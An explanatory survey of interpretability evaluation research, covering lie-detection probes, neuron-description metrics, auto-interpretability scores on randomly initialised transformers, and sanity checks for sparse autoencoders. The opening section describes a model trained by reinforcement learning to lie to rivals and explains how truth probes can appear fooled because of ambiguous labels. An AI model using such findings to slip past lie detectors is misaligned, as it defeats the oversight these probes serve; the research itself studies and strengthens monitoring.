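The label can also be ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied probes meant to detect whether a language model is lying. In a simple game, the prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. If a researcher trains a "truth" probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe have identical training labels and are the same probe.

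With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer always have opposite labels, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained the model Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on allies then had a truth AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, averaged over three training runs, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. The truth could still be read from the same activations, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on them. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

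Neither random labels nor untrained networks would have revealed the problem. A control task measures how well the probe can memorize, and an untrained network shows how much the trained one adds. On the conversations with allies, both tests would give the same results whether the label was called "truth" or "prescribed answer". Ordinary validation doesn't help either. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

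Including conversations in which the two labels disagree removes the ambiguity, although it requires labelled examples of the model being asked to lie. The successful probe also had about twice as much training data as the one that failed, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. And since the prompt states the secret bit, the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than what the model believes. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit, but none of the models tested on it lied reliably.

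## Scores for neuron descriptions when concept labels are removed or added

To describe a neuron, researchers look at the inputs that activate it and write a short description, such as "dogs". They then score the description by comparing those inputs with the inputs that contain dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for this comparison by randomly removing or adding concept labels and checking whether the score fell. Only five clearly passed, and several of the most widely used metrics failed.

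### Comparing a neuron with a concept

Each metric compares two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the neuron's activations. The other records whether the concept is present, either as 1 or 0 or as a probability. Some metrics also need a cutoff for counting the neuron as firing, such as being in the top 0.5% of its activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this framework, which they call NeuronEval. The evaluations differ in their metric, their dataset, the source of their labels (people, a labelled dataset or another model) and whether an entry stands for a whole input or for a single pixel or token. In the most common human evaluation, people see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits. This effectively measures recall, the share of firing inputs that contain the concept.

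Precision and recall depend on which list counts as the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept label as the prediction, as if someone had read the description and guessed when the neuron would fire. If "both" is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, then:

- precision = both / inputs where the concept is present
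- recall = both / inputs where the neuron fires
- intersection over union (IoU) = both / inputs where the neuron fires, the concept is present, or both

Some studies reverse the roles, which swaps precision and recall.

Suppose a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, and the only pets in the dataset are dogs and cats. The description "animal" has perfect recall, since every pet is an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision, since every dog is a pet. Of the three descriptions "animal", "dog" and "pet", only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

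### The two tests

The tests simulate descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, and running them doesn't require knowing what the concepts mean. Let n be the number of inputs and m the number that have the label.

- In the missing-labels test, each of the m labels survives with probability 1/2.
- In the extra-labels test, all m labels stay, and every other input gains a label with probability m / (n − m). This doubles the number of labels on average.

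Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if the score fell by this margin for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This had to hold both on average across eight settings with real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present.

The eight settings were:

- ImageNet photographs: output neurons of a vision transformer, and hidden neurons of ResNet-50
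- Places365 photographs of scenes: output neurons of ResNet-18, and its hidden neurons
- CUB200 photographs of birds: neurons trained to detect attributes such as wing colour, and linear probes for the same attributes on the image encoder CLIP
- web text: output neurons for the 500 most common tokens in GPT-2 small, and the same in GPT-2 XL

For output neurons, the correct concept is the class or token that the neuron predicts. Hidden neurons have no official concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues assigned each one the label with the highest IoU. This gives IoU an advantage in the two hidden-neuron settings, because a random change to that label will usually lower its IoU.

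F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC is the chance that an input where the neuron fires has a higher concept label than an input where it doesn't, counting ties as half. Inverse AUC is the chance that an input with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than an input without it. MAD is the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean on the rest. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. "Top-and-random" correlation uses a small sample, half of it drawn from the neuron's highest activations.

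The table shows the percentage of neurons whose score fell:

| Metric | Missing, average | Extra, average | Missing, ResNet-18 output | Extra, ResNet-18 output | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.4 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | 84.4 | 98.0 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 56.8 | 98.9 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 56.8 | 98.9 | Yes |
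| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 99.1 | 59.4 | No |
| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8 | 60.3 | 95.1 | 48.7 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 48.1 | 98.9 | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 41.5 | 100.0 | No |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | 47.0 | 99.7 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | No |

### A worked example

Suppose the neuron fires on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the concept is present on 100, and 80 inputs are in both groups. Halving the labels leaves about 50, of which about 40 are on inputs where the neuron fires. Doubling them adds 100 labels among the 900 unlabelled inputs. The neuron fires on only 20 of these, so on average about 2.2 of the new labels land on inputs where it fires.

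| | Original | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the label | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Labelled inputs where the neuron fires | 80 | 40 | 82.2 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Recall can't fall when labels are added, because new labels can only increase the overlap and the denominator, the number of firing inputs, stays at 100. Precision stays the same on average when labels are removed at random, because firing and silent inputs lose the same proportion of their labels. In any single draw it may rise or fall slightly, which is why the first table shows it falling for nearly half the neurons. IoU falls in both tests because its denominator includes both firing inputs without the label and labelled inputs where the neuron is silent.

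Even so, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of ResNet-18's output neurons when labels were missing. They passed only because the test averages over settings. The likely cause is a very strict cutoff for firing. Suppose 100 inputs have the concept but only the top 5 activations count as firing, and all 5 have the label. IoU is then 5/100, or 0.05. After half the labels are removed, IoU rises to 3/52 (0.058) if three of the five keep their labels and falls to 2/53 (0.038) if two do, so it is about as likely to rise as to fall. Recall failed to fall for 4.3% of these neurons, which fits this explanation, since the chance that all the firing inputs keep their labels is 3.1% with five of them and 6.3% with four. A metric that passes on average can therefore still be insensitive at a particular cutoff.

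### Rare concepts and biased samples

Most of the other failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose the worked example had 100,000 inputs and the same 100 firings, 100 labels and 80 overlaps. Halving the labels would lower accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree, from 99.96% to 99.93%. That change is too small to count, while IoU would still fall from 0.67 to 0.36. MAD is insensitive for a similar reason. Removing a random half of the dog labels hardly changes the neuron's average activation on the labeled pictures, and the pictures that lost their labels hardly affect the average of the much larger unlabeled group.

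Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. The top-and-random version of correlation used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. If one input in 1,000 has the concept, doubling the labels has about a 2.5% chance of changing the label of any of the 25 random inputs. In the simulation of an ideal neuron for a concept this rare, the score fell 2.7% of the time. For real neurons it fell about half the time in most settings, as would be expected from sampling noise alone.

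### Neurons with a known concept

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a positive control on neurons whose correct description they knew. They scored over a million neuron-description pairs with each metric and measured how well it ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation had the highest average over ten settings at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.814. Precision was close behind at 0.804 despite failing the missing-labels test, and recall averaged 0.672.

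Results like these depend heavily on which wrong descriptions are available. When the candidates were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, recall and MAD both scored 0.999. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories and neurons for them, recall dropped to 0.083 and MAD to 0.187, while correlation still scored 0.940. A benchmark whose candidate descriptions are all equally specific would not show these drops.

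### Published evaluations that used failing metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues classified the human evaluations of three description methods, Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, as measuring recall or something close to it. Two of these three researchers had created CLIP-Dissect. INVERT used inverse AUC, *COSY* (2024) used inverse AUC and MAD, and MAIA used a variant of MAD. OpenAI and Anthropic used top-and-random correlations when they scored descriptions with language models.

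Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using one of the five metrics that pass and not relying on any failing metric by itself. Of the five, they prefer correlation to cosine similarity, because a metric's result should not change when a constant is added to every activation. The next layer's biases could cancel such a shift, but adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons cut cosine similarity's result on the positive control from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation subtracts the mean first, so its result did not change.

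Older evaluations had practical reasons for their choice of metric. Recall requires less labeling because people need to label only the inputs that activate the neuron most. *COSY* generates images from the description and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to control images. Some control images may also contain the concept without being labeled for it, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept that insensitivity to missing labels is an advantage in this case. But inverse AUC and MAD still can't penalize a description for being too narrow. One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, and combine them into F1.

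### Later evaluations

Labelling every input is expensive, and labelling mistakes matter more when concepts are rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time even on clear concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 images as lizards for each real one. The study therefore showed raters the most informative images, corrected for the uneven sampling, and used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a vision-language model's estimates.

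The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, had the highest average correlation (0.195), followed by CLIP-Dissect (0.160). Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, probably because they focus on the highest activations and describe them too narrowly. Two of the study's authors had created both leading methods, although Linear Explanations also led when the raters' answers were combined without the vision-language model. Even its correlation is low, accounting for about 4% of the variation in activations, though rating errors probably reduced it.

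The choice of metric can also change which method wins. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) added correlation to *COSY*'s metrics because those had failed the label tests. On a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, its method scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect on *COSY*'s AUC (0.94 to 0.84) but lower on correlation (0.036 to 0.057). The same reversal occurred on ResNet-18. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also reports correlation alongside the mean activation on generated images, and acknowledges that mean activation doesn't measure specificity.

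### Errors that the label tests miss

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Errors in real descriptions may not be random, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with real narrower and broader categories in place of random labels. Scores on the five passing metrics still fell for over 90% of neurons, and recall still never fell when the category was too broad.

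The tests change how many inputs have a label, but they don't replace one concept with another that occurs in the same places. If every boat in a dataset is on water and no other picture shows water, "boat" and "water" have identical labels, so every metric must give them the same score, and only different data could separate them. A low score is also ambiguous, because the description may be poor or the neuron may have no simple description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise this problem for sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

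The label tests also don't measure what a neuron does to the network's output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron fired on all and only the text that its description covered, then intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the concept's effect on the model's behaviour. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A metric that passes both label tests could detect the errors in where a neuron fires, but not the missing causal effect.

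## Automatic interpretability scores on untrained language models

The label tests damage a description's concept labels and leave the neuron unchanged. Another test keeps the scoring pipeline but replaces the language model under study with one that has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders, which can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. In many settings, the auto-interpretability scores barely fell.

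### How one language model scores another's description

The model that writes the descriptions, called the explainer, reads passages in which the latent is active and summarizes what the active tokens (words or word fragments) have in common. A second model, the scorer, gets this description and some new passages. There are three common ways to score it:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
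- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and judges which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.

Suppose a latent fires on the word "papers" and its description is "written documents". For the sentence "She signed the papers on Monday", a simulation should give a high value to "papers" and zero to everything else. In detection, the scorer should classify the sentence as activating the latent. In fuzzing, it should accept the sentence if "papers" is marked and reject it if "Monday" is marked. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation because they need only one judgement per passage.

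Researchers often report detection and fuzzing as an AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy can have a higher baseline. For example, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each description on ten random passages and four that activate the latent. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the random passages, a scorer that ignored the description and rejected every passage would be 71% accurate.

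### Five versions of each network

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces every weight matrix
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained token embeddings and the matrix that turns the last layer into predictions
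- the "step-0" model, which has the weights that Pythia had before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which a fresh random vector replaces a token's embedding every time the token occurs

They trained new autoencoders on each version, covering every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. This differs from tests that scramble or freeze parts of the autoencoder itself. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions for 100 random latents per autoencoder and scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

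The overall results are curves, on which the trained model and the three random ones lie close together while the control stays near chance. The paper also prints individual fuzzing scores for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Their averages are below, along with token entropy, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
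|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The average AUROC over all eight layers is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomized models, 0.84 for the step-0 model and 0.49 for the control. In the later layers, the trained model scores lower than the random ones. Eight latents per cell are too few to establish a gap of this size, but the curves for the full samples also show the trained model's scores declining in the later layers at this model size.

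The control scores at chance even though it keeps the trained layers. The fully re-randomized model keeps no trained weights, yet it scores about as well as the trained model. The score therefore depends heavily on whether each token has a consistent vector, and very little on whether the network has been trained.

Among these 80 latents, the only one with a perfect score comes from a network with random layers. The latent fires on the ampersand and is described as doing so. The score is correct, since anyone who reads the description can predict when the latent fires, but it is not evidence that the network learned something about ampersands.

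Some other high scores are harder to defend. In the fully re-randomized model, the description "polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.946 for a latent whose printed examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The latent may also fire on words outside those examples, but a reader who saw only the score would have no reason to check.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with detection instead of fuzzing, with ten times as much training data for the autoencoders, and with different dictionary sizes, and the pattern held. They also trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. However, autoencoders trained on only one million tokens instead of one billion scored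 slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in the later ones.

### Why loss recovered doesn't work here

Researchers also evaluate autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations. The random models were generally closer to the trained model than to the control on these measures too. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, perhaps because re-randomizing preserves the overall size of the weights.

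Another common measure is loss recovered, which tests whether the language model still predicts text well when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations at one layer:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H is the model's prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions. H_orig is the loss with the real activations, H_SAE with the reconstruction, and H_zero with all the activations set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.7 and 10.0 for a trained model. Loss recovered is (3.7 − 10.0) / (3.0 − 10.0), or 0.9, so the reconstruction preserves 90% of the layer's contribution.

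A random model predicts badly whatever happens to its activations. Its loss might be 10.9 with the real activations and 10.8 with zeros in their place. Loss recovered is then 0.5 if the reconstruction gives a loss of 10.85, and −0.5 if it gives 10.75. The score changes this much because its denominator, the difference between the first two losses, is close to zero. The model also has no predictive ability to recover. Heap and colleagues therefore say that loss recovered makes sense only for the trained model.

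Karvonen and colleagues get around the problem by comparing the model's outputs with each other instead of with the correct next token:

score = 1 − D(P_SAE, P_orig) / D(P_zero, P_orig)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The score measures whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, good or bad, so it is also meaningful for a random model. In their comparison of a trained and a step-0 Pythia-1B, the trained model's autoencoders scored significantly higher.

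### Why a random network looks interpretable

Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text. Any one passage uses only a few of the many possible words and topics, so a description in those terms is sparse. A network has fewer dimensions than there are words and topics, but it can still represent them by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and sparse autoencoders are designed to undo it.

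A random layer doesn't necessarily destroy this structure. Let z be a long list of features that are mostly zero, and let the matrix D compress them into a shorter vector x:

x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The sparse features z remain, but their directions now come from WD instead of D. An autoencoder learns its directions from the activations, so it can learn the new ones just as well. This argument leaves out the non-linear steps in a real layer.

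Heap and colleagues built toy data from 512 features compressed into 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. To include a non-linear step, they passed the data through a small random network, and they trained autoencoders on both its inputs and its outputs. They did the same with Gaussian noise for comparison. On the inputs, the autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the toy data than to reconstruct the noise equally accurately. On the outputs, this difference nearly disappeared because even the noise looked fairly sparse. A random network may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. With GloVe word vectors instead of toy data, the gap between the data and the noise was smaller on the inputs, and both looked sparser after passing through the random network.

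The paper does not settle which effect matters more in a full language model. Preservation seems to explain the high auto-interpretability scores better, because a description can predict a latent only if the latent has a consistent connection to the text, and sparsity that a network creates from noise has no such connection. The control's latents remain unpredictable throughout the network, which also supports this explanation, although the control's layers are trained.

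### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents in random networks were simpler than those in trained ones, even though the scores were similar. To test this, they took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculated how its activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

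Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. The table above shows the same pattern for Pythia-6.9B, where the trained model's entropy is no different from that of the random models in the first half of the network but several times higher in the second half.

Entropy alone is not enough to distinguish the trained model from the control, because the control's latents also fire on many different tokens, though without any pattern. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the two have the same average entropy. Unlike the control, the trained model has some latents with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score. One such latent, in layer 20, fires on surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.64, and its description, which mentions parts of personal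 names, scored 0.90. In the random models, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores.

Low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Such a latent has near-zero entropy, even though it may depend on something the network learned about mathematical prose, for instance. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness.

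### Evidence that training does make a difference

Bricken and colleagues had already tested a random network in 2023, made by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. This keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

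That conclusion came from inspecting the latents. Bricken and colleagues used automated scores for a different comparison, between latents and single neurons. Their scoring might have separated the two networks better than fuzzing did, because it used simulation and tested each description on passages from the latent's whole range of activation. A description that fitted only the strongest activations would therefore score lower. They also studied a much smaller network and trained their autoencoders on a different part of it, so their impressions may not apply to Pythia.

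Single-token latents could explain why the scores in the later study were so similar. They are the easiest to describe, because the description only has to name the token, and the easiest to score, because the scorer only has to look for that token. The examples from Heap and colleagues fit this explanation. For nine latents from their three kinds of random network, each latent's strongest activations all fall on one token, such as "trainers", "small" or "Stark". The average score of such latents can be high even if a random network contains nothing more complex.

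This is a good objection to the idea that random networks are as rich as trained ones, but it doesn't show that the score is valid. A metric that gives a perfect score for "fires on the ampersand" rewards an autoencoder for finding what was already in the input and can penalize it for finding something harder to describe.

The first version of the paper, posted in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, concluded that latents from random and trained models were about equally interpretable by this measure. The version at the 2026 ICLR conference is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It criticizes the metrics more than the autoencoders, a position that is easier to defend. The new title is still a little stronger than the abstract, in which Heap and colleagues say that the scores are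 similar "in many settings" and call the metrics useful but insufficient.

A comparison by Karvonen and colleagues shows why the qualification is needed. They trained autoencoders on layer 10 of both the trained Pythia-1B and its step-0 version, and scored the latents' descriptions by detection. The trained model's autoencoders scored slightly higher. Both sets scored far above a baseline that treats each dimension of the raw activations as a latent, but the benchmark's creators call this baseline notably weak.

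Other measures separated the two models more clearly. Probes for properties such as a text's topic or language, applied to the raw activations without the autoencoders, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. When probes could use only a few autoencoder latents, they did significantly better with latents from the trained model than with those from the random model, which did about as well as, or worse than, individual dimensions of the raw activations.

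The random model's autoencoders scored higher than the trained model's on one of the benchmark's measures, targeted probe perturbation. This test removes the latents associated with one category, such as dentists, and checks whether this harms the probe for that category without harming the others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the score measures changes in probe accuracy and the random model's probes started from a lower level. They designed the benchmark to compare autoencoders on the same model. The warning is fair, but it also means that a high score on this measure can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

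### How much the scores move for other reasons

A slight difference in favour of the trained model is useful only if the scores are stable. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a latent's score changes when the latent stays the same and some other part of the pipeline changes. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a larger open model, and varied four things:

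- the corpus that supplies the passages (general web text, Wikipedia or computer code, for example)
- the random draw of passages from one corpus
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the description, which they paraphrased

The score should clearly not change with the draw or the wording. It is less clear whether it should stay the same across corpora, because a latent that responds to code may well be easier to describe on code than on Wikipedia.

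They summarized stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the variance between latents is 0.01 and the variance of one latent's score across draws is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Estimates can come out slightly negative when the true value is near zero. Each cell gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

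| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores stay nearly the same after paraphrasing, as they should. But drawing new passages from the same corpus almost completely changes how the latents rank. With either method, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Fuzzing was unreliable under all four changes, including paraphrasing.

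The choice of autoencoder design affected scores much less than the random draw did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design for less than 7%. A researcher who scores two designs once each, on one draw, therefore can't safely attribute a small difference in scores to the designs. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting the ICC. They tested only one layer of each model and one scorer, so the percentages may differ for other layers and scorers.

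The ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because the latents differ so little that even modest noise hides their order. If nearly every latent in a dictionary scored about 0.9, the ICC would be low even though the average score was dependable.

This instability matters for Heap and colleagues' result because they relied mainly on fuzzing. It is unlikely to have produced the match between trained and random networks, since their main comparison averages scores over 100 latents, which cancels out much of the noise from individual latents, and they found the same pattern with detection. The scores of single latents, including the 0.90 for the surname latent, are much less reliable, and so is the evidence that only trained networks combine high entropy with high scores.

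## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks when part of the autoencoder is random

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on random language models. Two other studies kept a trained language model and put random values into the SAE instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, February 2026) trained SAEs with one part fixed at or near its random starting values. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, May 2026) damaged an SAE after training. In both studies, benchmark scores hardly fell, but the results on one benchmark, causal editing, seem to contradict each other.

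### The encoder, the decoder and the benchmarks

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the language model's activation vector x into a list of latent activations z, and the decoder turns z into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are biases, and f sets most of the latents to zero. Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when it is active, and a column in the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices so that x̂ stays close to x while few latents are active. L0 is the average number of active latents.

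Suppose a latent fires on the names of French cities. If its decoder direction is the one the language model uses for France, activating the latent should make the model treat a city as French. If the direction is unrelated to France, "French cities" still correctly describes when the latent fires, but activating it does something else.

Some benchmarks would notice the difference and others could not. These are the main ones in the suite by Karvonen and colleagues:

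- Sparse probing finds the few latents whose activations differ most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a probe on those latents. It uses only the encoder.
- Auto-interpretability scores a description of when a latent fires, so it also uses only the encoder.
- RAVEL measures causal editing. It copies selected latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and decodes the result back into the language model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of two rates, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other facts alone.
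- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, such as one for profession that also relies on gender. It zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
RAVEL and SCR use both halves, and so does targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the test from the same suite that removes one category's latents.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

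Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features, and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

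The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, the R² between the reconstruction and the original activations. In one version of the data, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Two popular designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 225 (7%) and 297 (9%) of the 3,200 features. Almost all of these were among the most frequent features. When every feature was equally common, both designs explained 67% of the variance and recovered three features.

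A reconstruction can be this good because 3,200 random directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly densely. The direction closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. A combination of 20 such directions can account for much more, even if none of them is a true feature.

According to the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), three of the four designs recovered 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered more. TopK keeps the k largest latent activations for each input, while BatchTopK chooses the largest across a batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified data because its advantage didn't carry over to real activations. But they judged that with the benchmarks whose validity they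 dispute, so TopK may have recovered more real features without scoring higher.

They also ran all four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. With k set to 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned one was 0.64. The other designs explained 77% to 84%, with average similarities from 0.31 to 0.44. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance and feature recovery. Explained variance can therefore still help to compare SAEs, but a score of 80% on its own is weak evidence of how many true features an SAE has found.

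### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For the experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents, and compared normal training with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder trains as usual.
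- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

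The abstract compares the baselines' scores with those of trained SAEs on three benchmarks: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A reader could easily conclude that one random SAE nearly matched a trained one on everything. In fact, the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. These are the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

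| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder does well on probing but much worse than the trained SAE on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on causal editing but poorly on probing. The frozen decoder's directions are random, but they come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance dropped to 0.430 and its one-latent probing score to 0.669.

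With five latents instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder grows from 0.029 to 0.052, and its lead over the soft-frozen decoder grows from 0.062 to 0.126. Using one latent makes the benchmark harder for every SAE and seems to understate the benefit of training.

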